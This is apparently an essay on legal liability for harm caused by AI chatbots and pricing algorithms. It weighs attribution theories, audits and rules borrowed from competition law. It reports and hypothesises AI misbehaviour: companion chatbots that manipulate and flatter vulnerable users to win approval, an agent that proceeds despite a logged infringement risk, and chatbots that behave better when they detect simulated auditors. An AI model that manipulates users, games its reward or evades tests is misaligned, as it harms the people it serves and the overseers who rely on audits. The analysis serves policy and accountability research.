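If a pricing program is like an employee, its owner answers even for strategies nobody could have predicted, but if it is more like a contractor, the owner could escape responsibility for an unforeseeable strategy it did not direct. A program that a shop runs and can switch off seems closer to an employee, while a supplier's service that the shop cannot inspect or adjust seems closer to a contractor. *VM Remonts* was about people, so the ruling does not settle how to classify either kind of program.

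### Evidence of fault in the system itself

A court that knows whose system it was may still have to decide how much each firm was at fault. *Operational Agency* proposes using the system's observable features as evidence. The system's goal is evidence of its makers' purpose, the risks it can predict are evidence of what they could foresee, and its safeguards are evidence of their care. For the companion, a court would examine the approval reward, any risk scores the system attached to conversations, and whether the firms had tried to stop it from turning users against their families.

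The court would then draw a graph of the people, firms and AI systems involved, with arrows showing how each influenced the others. It would weight each arrow as heavy, moderate or light, depending on how far that step promoted a harmful goal, ignored a foreseeable risk or fell short of proper care. Because the AI systems cannot bear liability, the court would trace fault back through them to people and firms.

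In the paper's main example, a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system creates helper programs that copy protected material. The system records a high probability of copyright infringement in its log but goes ahead. In the paper's analysis, the developer bears heavy responsibility and the user bears little. If the user had told the system to bypass a competitor's access controls, the user would bear heavy responsibility too.

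On the companion's graph, the adapting firm and the app company would probably have the heaviest arrows. The laboratory's would be lighter unless its own tests had revealed the problem. Experts using the graph have to state their reasons, but the weights are qualitative judgments, as *Operational Agency* acknowledges. Two experts could therefore agree on which arrows to draw and still disagree about who was most to blame.

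Some of the proposed evidence could also reward ignorance, as the Nessie ruling might, because a firm may log less if logged warnings count against it. Two proposed measures would help. *Operational Agency* would have legislatures require records for high-risk systems, and Gervais and Nay would let courts draw conclusions against a firm that cannot reconstruct what its system did. But *Operational Agency* goes too far in suggesting that developers cannot claim ignorance of risks described in their training data. The training data of a model trained on much of the internet describes almost every known danger, so its developer would be treated as knowing about all of them.

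Bathaee would instead change the legal tests according to how closely people supervise a system and how well they can understand its decisions.

| | Transparent system | Opaque system |
|---|---|---|
| More supervision | Courts apply the usual tests of intent and causation. | Courts ask whether the person was justified in relying on a system they could not understand. |
| Less supervision | Courts ask whether the firm took reasonable care in testing, limiting and monitoring the system. | Courts ask whether it was reasonable to release the system at all. If not, the firm answers even for effects it could not foresee. |

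The companion belongs in the bottom right corner because nobody approves its replies and nobody can fully explain them. A court would ask whether harm was a foreseeable result of releasing such a system to work alone, not whether anyone could have foreseen the remark about the sister. A firm therefore could not use its system's opacity as an excuse. But most chatbots built on large language models would fall in the same corner, so the scale does little to separate careful firms from careless ones. A court would have to do that by judging whether the release was reasonable.

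### Behaviour that nobody predicted

Suppose the AI companion learns that users rate it more highly after sleeping badly, and begins asking them unsettling questions late at night, a behavior nobody had thought to test for.

Hilbert holds that unexpected behaviour weakens the link to human choices but never breaks it, and asks whether the category of harm was foreseeable. The answer depends on how broadly a court describes the category. Few people would have foreseen a chatbot that keeps users awake to improve its ratings, but Williams and colleagues had already shown in 2024 that a chatbot trained on approval can learn to exploit vulnerable users. A sensible category would be broad enough to suggest a precaution. Here, the firms could have checked how the companion affected vulnerable users over several days, which might have revealed that it was keeping them awake.

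When the behaviour fits no known category, *Operational Agency* finds no fault if a reasonable developer could not have predicted it, the system's records contained no warning signs, and its safeguards were sound. Gervais and Nay would still be inclined to treat the behaviour as the firm's conduct, because an agent's unpredictability has never been a complete defence for the principal. These positions are compatible because attribution establishes only whose conduct it was. Whether the firm is liable still depends on whether the rule requires fault.

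### Behaviour that a firm knew about and left in place

Suppose instead that forty users complain about the late-night questions, and the app company leaves the companion unchanged because subscriptions are rising. The theories largely support holding the company responsible for what happens next. Hilbert cites a case in which parents had a duty to act once they knew their child was bullying someone online. Gervais and Nay note that courts can treat a deliberate refusal to investigate as knowledge. Under agency law, a principal who knowingly keeps the benefit of an unauthorized act may be treated as having approved it. The travel agencies in *Eturas* likewise risked liability once they knew about the discount cap and did nothing.

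The other firms' positions are less clear, because the knowledge may be split among the companies. The app company has the complaints, the adapting firm has the training records that would explain them, and the laboratory may have heard of similar behaviour in other apps. Some US courts add together what different employees of one company know, so that a company cannot plead ignorance by keeping its departments apart, but this doctrine does not normally combine the knowledge of separate companies. A duty to pass complaints up the chain would therefore prevent the adapting firm and the laboratory from saying later that nobody had told them, as well as speeding up repairs.

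### Behaviour that arises between two systems

Suppose a shopper uses an assistant that one firm has trained to win her approval, and a retailer uses another firm's sales program, trained to increase revenue. The sales program learns to release stock in small batches so it can truthfully report that only two items are left. The assistant learns that the shopper is pleased when it tells her it got her the last one. She soon starts buying things she does not need. When each system is tested alone, the sales program makes true statements and the assistant pleases its user.

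If a court attributed each program's conduct to its own principal, as Gervais and Nay suggest, it might find that both firms had behaved lawfully. The graph in *Operational Agency* can show how the programs affect each other, but its antitrust example is RealPage, where a single supplier collected data from many landlords and so has a heavy arrow. The shopper's case has no central supplier, so every arrow in its graph might be light.

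Hilbert notes that when several parties cause a harm that can't be divided among them, the law can make each liable for all of it. This helps the shopper only if the firms are liable at all. Hilbert's other model, the US law on cleaning up polluted land, would help more, because a company that contributed waste can be liable even if it wasn't careless. Bathaee would also make firms broadly liable, however careful they were, when an autonomous system operates in a highly interconnected market. Financial trading is the clearest example, but online shopping may come to resemble it as programs make more purchases from other programs.

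### Liability without control

Firms may object that making them pay for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent is unfair. Bathaee makes a practical version of this argument against strict liability as a general rule. Strict liability is meant to encourage precautions and insurance, but a firm cannot plan for a harm it cannot predict. Large companies might take the risk anyway, while new ones would stay out of the market. Bathaee still accepts something equivalent to strict liability in dangerous settings such as medical procedures, because the firm chose to use a system it did not understand where mistakes would harm others.

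The same reply can apply to less dangerous products. Nobody at the app company chose the remark about the sister, but the company decided whether to release the companion, whom to offer it to, and whether to monitor it. The company also profits from the system's unpredictability, since a companion limited to prepared answers would probably attract fewer subscribers. If the company keeps the revenue from behavior the system learned in training, it is reasonable to make it pay when such behavior harms users.

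Courts have reasoned similarly about employers. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), which Hilbert cites, a drunken sailor returning to his ship turned some wheels on a dry dock and partly sank the dock. Although nobody could have predicted that particular act, the court held the government, his employer, liable because damage by sailors going to and from a ship was a characteristic risk of keeping a crew there.

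This reasoning supports compensation better than punishment, since a careful firm does not deserve blame for bad luck. Firms along the chain also differ in their control over release. A laboratory can withdraw a model it rents out, but it cannot recall copies of a model it has published for download. Profit alone is too broad a test for responsibility, because an investor or an app store may earn money from the companion without any practical say in how it behaves.

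The app company is the fairest defendant for this user to sue first, because it controlled the release to her and took her money. She would not have to find out which firm had caused the companion to talk about her sister that way. The app company could then try to recover part of the cost from the adapting firm or the laboratory.

That would not help her if the app company had gone bankrupt. Gervais and Nay suggest compulsory insurance or a shared compensation fund. Hilbert points to the US fund for vaccine injuries, which gets its money from a tax on each dose. About 60 percent of its awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury. A levy on chatbot subscriptions could pay for a similar fund, but somebody would first have to decide which injuries it covered. Serious mental illness would be an obvious candidate, but the fund would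 probably not cover a missed weekend with a sister.

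## Which parts of competition law carry over to manipulation

The case for borrowing from competition law runs as follows:

1. Algorithmic collusion and emergent manipulation both arise when a firm tunes a program to increase a lawful objective.
2. In both cases the law cannot act, because nobody had the state of mind it requires.
3. A test of the program can take the place of a test of anyone's mind.
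4. A court can tell a firm which designs to avoid without running its business.

If all four premises hold, reforms meant for collusion should also work for manipulation. Sethi uses versions of the last two premises to answer the problems of proof and remedy in pricing, but applying them to manipulation needs a separate defence.

### Lawful objectives

The first premise is largely true. Azzutti and Stiehl (2021), summarizing their study with Ringe, treat collusion and market manipulation as dangers of the same trading programs. Willis argues in *Deception by Design* that digital marketing will produce deception if the law leaves the design process unchecked. But some cases don't fit it. According to Schwartz (2026), simple programs that mimic competing prices can collude by accident, and a chatbot can pick up manipulative habits from the text it imitates.

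The two objectives also differ in how closely they match what the company wants. A pricing program that keeps prices high does what its owner bought it to do, because the extra money customers pay is profit. Thumbs-up ratings are only a proxy for what the chatbot company wants, which is a product people like. The company could find a better measure and still have a product to sell, although it has less reason to look for one if the flattery brings in subscriptions.

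*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso 2026) directly compares manipulation with algorithmic collusion. It simulates six sellers, a platform that ranks their products and an AI shopping agent that chooses for the customer. The agent favours products near the top of the list, as real agents do. In a test that Affonso cites, Claude Sonnet 4 chose from the top half 77 percent of the time. The platform and the sellers were Q-learning programs like those of Calvano and colleagues. The platform learned to rank products by what sellers paid, and the sellers learned to write descriptions that swayed the agent. Customers' gain, measured as quality minus price, was 37 percent lower than in a fair market, although nobody had told either side to exploit the agent.

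"Collusion" is a loose word for this. Two shops that keep a price high must each resist the temptation to undercut the other, but the platform and the sellers had no such temptation. They were more like two firms manipulating the same victim, in this case a program. Affonso also reports that the joint harm was more than double what the separate effects would predict. That figure is doubtful because the sellers placed no bids in the runs where only the platform learned. The platform's profit in the model comes entirely from bids, so it had nothing to learn from in those runs.

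### The missing mental state

*AI and Interdependent Pricing* gives a version of the second premise. It argues that AI will probably be unable to form intent for the foreseeable future, that civil liability requires intent, and that rivals' interdependent pricing may therefore escape the law. But the coffee-machine owners escape section 1 of the Sherman Act because they made no agreement, and proving that their programs had intentions would not show that the owners had agreed.

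A single firm can manipulate people, and doing so is often unlawful without proof of intent. The EU's directive on unfair practices and the FTC's consumer-protection tests do not require such proof, and neither does the AI Act's ban, on the European Commission's reading. *Consumer Rights and Algorithms* (2026) explains that US states' own statutes on deceptive practices also use the test of what would mislead a reasonable consumer. Proof of intent is required in a few areas, such as under the US rules on spoofing.

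A single firm setting prices on its own is a closer parallel to the chatbot case than collusion is. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) argues that one firm with a superior pricing algorithm can raise prices even in a competitive market, and that antitrust law cannot solve this because nobody has colluded. The chatbot company also acts alone, but consumer law has rules that cover the company's conduct.

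The second premise is therefore the weakest of the four. The law on manipulation has a different problem. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's point that the relevant rules are scattered, which makes a consistent legal account hard to build. The rules may appear in contract, tort, competition, consumer or employment law, among other places, so a manipulated user may have several possible claims but none designed for her case.

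### What a person would otherwise have believed

Testing a program means comparing its behaviour with a benchmark, which in pricing is the competitive price. An authority has to estimate that price from costs and demand and may get it wrong, but economists broadly agree on how to define it.

Nobody agrees on what a person would have believed or wanted if the system had left her alone. Carroll and colleagues describe two ways around this. One is to estimate "natural shifts", the changes in people's preferences that would have happened without the system. The other is to list in advance what the system should have no incentive to change, such as moods and beliefs. Both involve value judgments. For example, if people would have become more polarized anyway, it is unclear whether a feed that leaves them equally polarized is acceptable.

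Factual deception is easier to judge because the truth is the benchmark. The traveller either has a booking or she doesn't. For choices with no right answer, an experiment can provide a benchmark, at least for a group.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked 1,510 people to make ten decisions each, drawn from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Even so, compared with deciding alone, talking to it narrowed the gap between the decisions of people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations. Most of the 249 experts the researchers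 surveyed had expected it to widen the gap. The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap by only 0.03, which was not reliably different from deciding alone.

Whether the more sycophantic chatbot distorts decisions depends on what it is compared with. It seems harmless compared with deciding alone, but it leaves people about 0.18 standard deviations further apart than the ordinary chatbot does. Conlon and Schwardmann prefer the comparison with deciding alone, and note that the experiments by Cheng and colleagues had no group that decided without AI. A regulator could reasonably compare the two chatbots instead if people would use a chatbot anyway.

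A control group shows an average effect, but not whether one lonely user would otherwise have gone to dinner with her friends. These conversations also lasted about three minutes, not months. Both limits matter more for a claimant seeking damages than for a regulator who wants to change the product.

### Why a regret audit would pass the manipulator

Hartline's audit looks for sellers that passed up a profit. A shop's best reply to a rival's high price is usually to undercut it, which also helps customers, so passing up that profit is a warning sign of collusion.

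With manipulation, the firm's interest and the user's can conflict. In the earlier calculation, susceptible users approved of a manipulative reply with probability 0.95 and a candid one with probability 0.40. The results over 1,000 conversations with such users would be as follows.

| | Approvals earned | Approvals from the other kind of reply | Regret per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative chatbot | 950 | 400 | 0 |
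| Candid chatbot | 400 | 950 | 0.55 |

The audit would pass the manipulative chatbot and fail the candid one. This is an inference from the definition of regret, since Hartline proposed the audit only for prices. But one of Hartline's examples, in which a player exploits a learning program, suggests the same result.

In that game, the learner has three choices and favours whichever would have earned the most so far. Suppose there are 200 rounds. For the first 100, the other player makes the learner's first choice earn 0.1 a round. The other player then switches to a move that makes this choice lose 1 a round. The learner stays with it for about ten more rounds, until the losses cancel the earlier gains. It then moves to its second choice, which always earns it nothing but earns the other player 2 a round. Over the last 90 rounds, the other player collects 180. The learner's third choice would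 have earned it 1 in each of those rounds, but the learner avoids that choice because it did so badly in the first half.

The learner, who is the victim here, has a swap regret (the stricter measure) of 90 / 200 = 0.45 a round. The exploiter has none, because no different move would have earned more against what the learner actually did.

A manipulator will sometimes show regret too. A company that offers free months to make users dependent gives up income now to earn more later, and the audit would count the lost income as regret because it holds users' behaviour fixed. But the audit would give the same result for a company that offers discounts for ordinary reasons.

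To audit the users instead, an authority would need to know how much they valued each conversation. If it assumed whatever value made their behaviour look most sensible, as Hartline's audit does with sellers' costs, it would conclude that a lonely user who returned every night valued the flattery highly.

### A test with simulated users

An authority could instead test for one specific behaviour by running the real system on simulated people, which Carroll and colleagues call a "sock puppet audit". This exposes no real people to manipulation, but the results are only as reliable as the simulation of how people respond.

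Suppose an authority wants to know whether a companion chatbot discourages lonely users from seeing their friends. The test could have four steps:

1. Testers write profiles of lonely users, and a language model plays them.
2. The simulated user mentions a plan to see friends in each of 400 separate conversations.
3. A judge, either a person or another model, marks each reply that discourages the plan.
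4. The chatbot passes if the judge marks nine replies or fewer.

The pass mark depends on what the authority will tolerate. Here the authority treats discouragement in 1 percent of conversations as an occasional slip and discouragement in 5 percent as a habit. If the conversations are independent and the judge makes no mistakes, the binomial distribution gives these chances of passing.

| Chatbot | Conversations with discouragement | Chance of passing |
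|---|---|---|
| Slips occasionally | 1% | 99.2% |
| Discourages lonely users habitually | 5% | 0.4% |
| Discourages only the susceptible 2% of users, but always does so, and is tested on a random mix of users | 2% | 72% |

The last row shows why testers need the right profiles for their simulated users. That chatbot manipulates every susceptible user, but it passes the test nearly three times in four because so few of the simulated users are susceptible. It would fail every time if they all were.

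The judge's mistakes can also make a chatbot that slips only occasionally more likely to fail. If the judge misses a fifth of the discouraging replies and wrongly marks 1 percent of the harmless ones, that chatbot's chance of failing rises from 0.8 percent to 18 percent. Testing many groups also raises the chance of failure. Even with a perfect judge, a chatbot that slips in 1 percent of conversations has about a one-in-three chance of failing at least one of 50 separate tests. If the authority repeats any failed test with new conversations and fails the chatbot only if it fails both, that chance drops to about 0.3 percent. The chance that a chatbot that slips habitually will pass any one test then rises only to about 0.8 percent.

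The simulated people are the weakest part of such a test. Pricing programs coordinate poorly with unfamiliar partners, and a chatbot trained on real users may likewise respond differently to simulated ones, or behave better if it recognizes that they are simulated. Passing the test is therefore weaker evidence than failing it, because a failure shows behaviour that the company can reproduce and investigate. Researchers are already building broadly similar tests, including *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulative behaviour over several turns of conversation.

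Counting manipulative replies does not show whether they work on people. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes an experiment that put manipulative farewells into a controlled chatbot conversation to test whether people stayed longer, and whether curiosity, guilt, anger or enjoyment explained the effect. Checking for enjoyment is useful because a company could fairly say that people stay when they are enjoying themselves, but would find it harder to defend a farewell that kept them there through guilt.

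### Telling a firm what to avoid

The fourth premise is stronger for manipulation than for pricing. If a court orders two shops to stop using coordinating programs, somebody still has to decide what the price should be, and each shop controls only half the pricing pattern, whereas a chatbot company controls its whole product. A court could order the company to stop its chatbot from announcing a booking before the booking system has confirmed it, or from pleading with users to stay when they say goodbye. Neither order would dictate a price or an opinion. Firms already make such changes. Carroll and colleagues note that recommender companies have deliberately ranked angry posts and clickbait lower. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within days.

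Affonso's simulation suggests that a modest change to a platform's ranking may sometimes be enough to keep sellers' learned tactics from harming customers. Letting sellers learn tactics left customers 7 to 9 percent better off when quality had at least a third of the weight in the ranking, but 69 percent worse off when the platform ranked products only by sellers' bids. A rule requiring platforms to give quality some weight would be easy to state and fairly easy to check.

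Rules on design can miss new tactics, though, as when the booking chatbot switched from lying to discouragement. Gal (2023) catalogues remedies for algorithmic coordination and lists prohibitions on an algorithm's design separately from those based on harm. The law on manipulation probably needs both kinds, so that a company that obeys the design rule must still check what its system does.

Warnings would be cheaper, but the evidence on them is mixed. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary chatbot moved people who used AI at least weekly away from their first leaning more than it moved less frequent users, perhaps because frequent users had learned to discount flattery. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates perfectly rational users who suspect that a chatbot is sycophantic but don't know how much. They quickly notice extreme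 sycophancy and become sceptical, but sycophancy can still draw them into a spiral of false belief. This suggests that a warning may help least when the flattery is moderate.

Gal also proposes "algorithmic consumers" to counter sellers' algorithms. In Affonso's simulation, however, the other agents learned to exploit the customer's own shopping agent. Customers were still 15 percent worse off when they overrode half of their agent's choices.

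### Competition for attention

Extra rivals generally make collusion harder, but it is less clear that they reduce manipulation. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have few incentives to curb sycophancy because it increases engagement. When El and Zou trained models to compete for an audience, the models mostly became more misleading. In Affonso's simulation, customers' losses rose from 17 percent with four sellers to 37 percent with six, then fell to 20 percent with 36.

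Evidence from the chatbot market is less worrying. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies. All the models supported the user's leaning more than they opposed it, but sycophancy had shown no significant trend since 2024. Participants also rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Cheng and colleagues found higher ratings for a sycophantic chatbot, but they compared it with a non-sycophantic one. The two results are compatible if people like flattery only up to a point. Competition would then keep sycophancy near the level most users like.

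That level could still harm a minority, and a company could give each user a different amount. Suppose two companion apps each earn 10 if both are candid. If only one flatters its lonely users, it earns 14 and the other earns 5. If both flatter them, each earns 8. Both companies would earn more if both stayed candid than if both flattered, but each earns more by flattering, whatever the other does. The coffee-machine shops have the same incentive to undercut each other. Competition law relies on that incentive because it lowers prices, but with the companion apps it leads to harm to users.

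The two companies could agree to stop flattering users, but an agreement between rivals on how to compete invites scrutiny under competition law. A rule that applied to every company would avoid that difficulty, and no company would lose users by obeying it.

### Six rules from competition law

No court appears to have ruled on any of the transfers below. The verdicts are inferences from how each rule works.

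| Rule or power | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for knowing of a scheme and not distancing oneself | Yes, in a stricter form | The company controls the chatbot, so it should have to correct or withdraw it. Objecting is not enough. |
| Prohibited properties, tested in simulation | Partly | Testers can look for a named behaviour. "Manipulation" is too vague to test for. |
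| Liability of common suppliers | Yes, for a different reason | A pricing supplier does harm by linking rivals. A model supplier can harm the users of a single app. |
| Limits on data inputs | Weakly | The revealing data come from the user's own messages, which the chatbot needs in order to help her. |
| Market-wide investigations | Yes, with a new legal test | They require no agreement and no guilty firm, and a remedy can cover every rival. |
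| Rewards for informants | Partly | There is no fellow conspirator to confess, but employees may know about complaints or failed tests. |

The travel agencies in *Eturas* could protect themselves by objecting to the discount cap or reporting it. An app company that rents its model could report manipulative behaviour to the supplier, but it should also switch off the feature until the supplier has fixed it. If companies are liable only for manipulation they know about, they may avoid looking for it, so a rule based on knowledge works best alongside a duty to test.

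Supplier liability for manipulation would not require a claimant to prove an agreement among rivals, which is the most awkward requirement in competition law. Harrington's test of whether prices rise with the number of subscribers would not be useful either. The number of apps using a model would still matter because a flaw in the model can spread to all of them. Xu and colleagues had 20 language models bid in simulated auctions, each under three different instructions. The unexplained parts of the bids were slightly correlated when two bidders used the same model (0.053) and almost uncorrelated when they used different ones (0.0001). The correlation is small and comes from bids rather than conversations, but it suggests that separate companies' apps can behave in similar ways because they share a model. A supplier that learns of manipulation in one app should therefore have to warn the other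 companies using its model.

Limits on data could help if they kept the chatbot from identifying susceptible users. Removing its memory of past conversations might keep its estimate of some users' susceptibility below one in twelve, the level at which manipulation became worthwhile. But the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues could identify its targets from indirect cues. Limits that kept a chatbot from noticing loneliness would also keep it from suggesting that a lonely user call a friend.

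In a UK market investigation, investigators examine whether competition is working well. Companies that compete vigorously by flattering people might pass that test, so investigators looking into manipulation would have to examine whether the market harms users. They could then require every company to run the same comparison with a control group, which outside researchers usually cannot do.

Competition authorities offer leniency to the first cartel member that confesses, which works because each member fears that another will confess first. A company acting alone has no such fear. Some authorities, including the UK's, also pay individuals for information about cartels, and these rewards would be easier to apply to manipulation. A reward would help if an employee had read complaints about the manipulation and seen managers ignore them. If nobody has noticed the manipulation, a reward can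 only encourage staff to look for it.

Some scholars want competition law to borrow from product liability. *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion* (Brambilla, 2026) proposes strict product liability for collusive algorithms, along with joint and vicarious liability, mandatory audits and compliance certificates. Product liability suits some victims of manipulation better than it suits overcharged coffee-machine buyers, who have lost only money.
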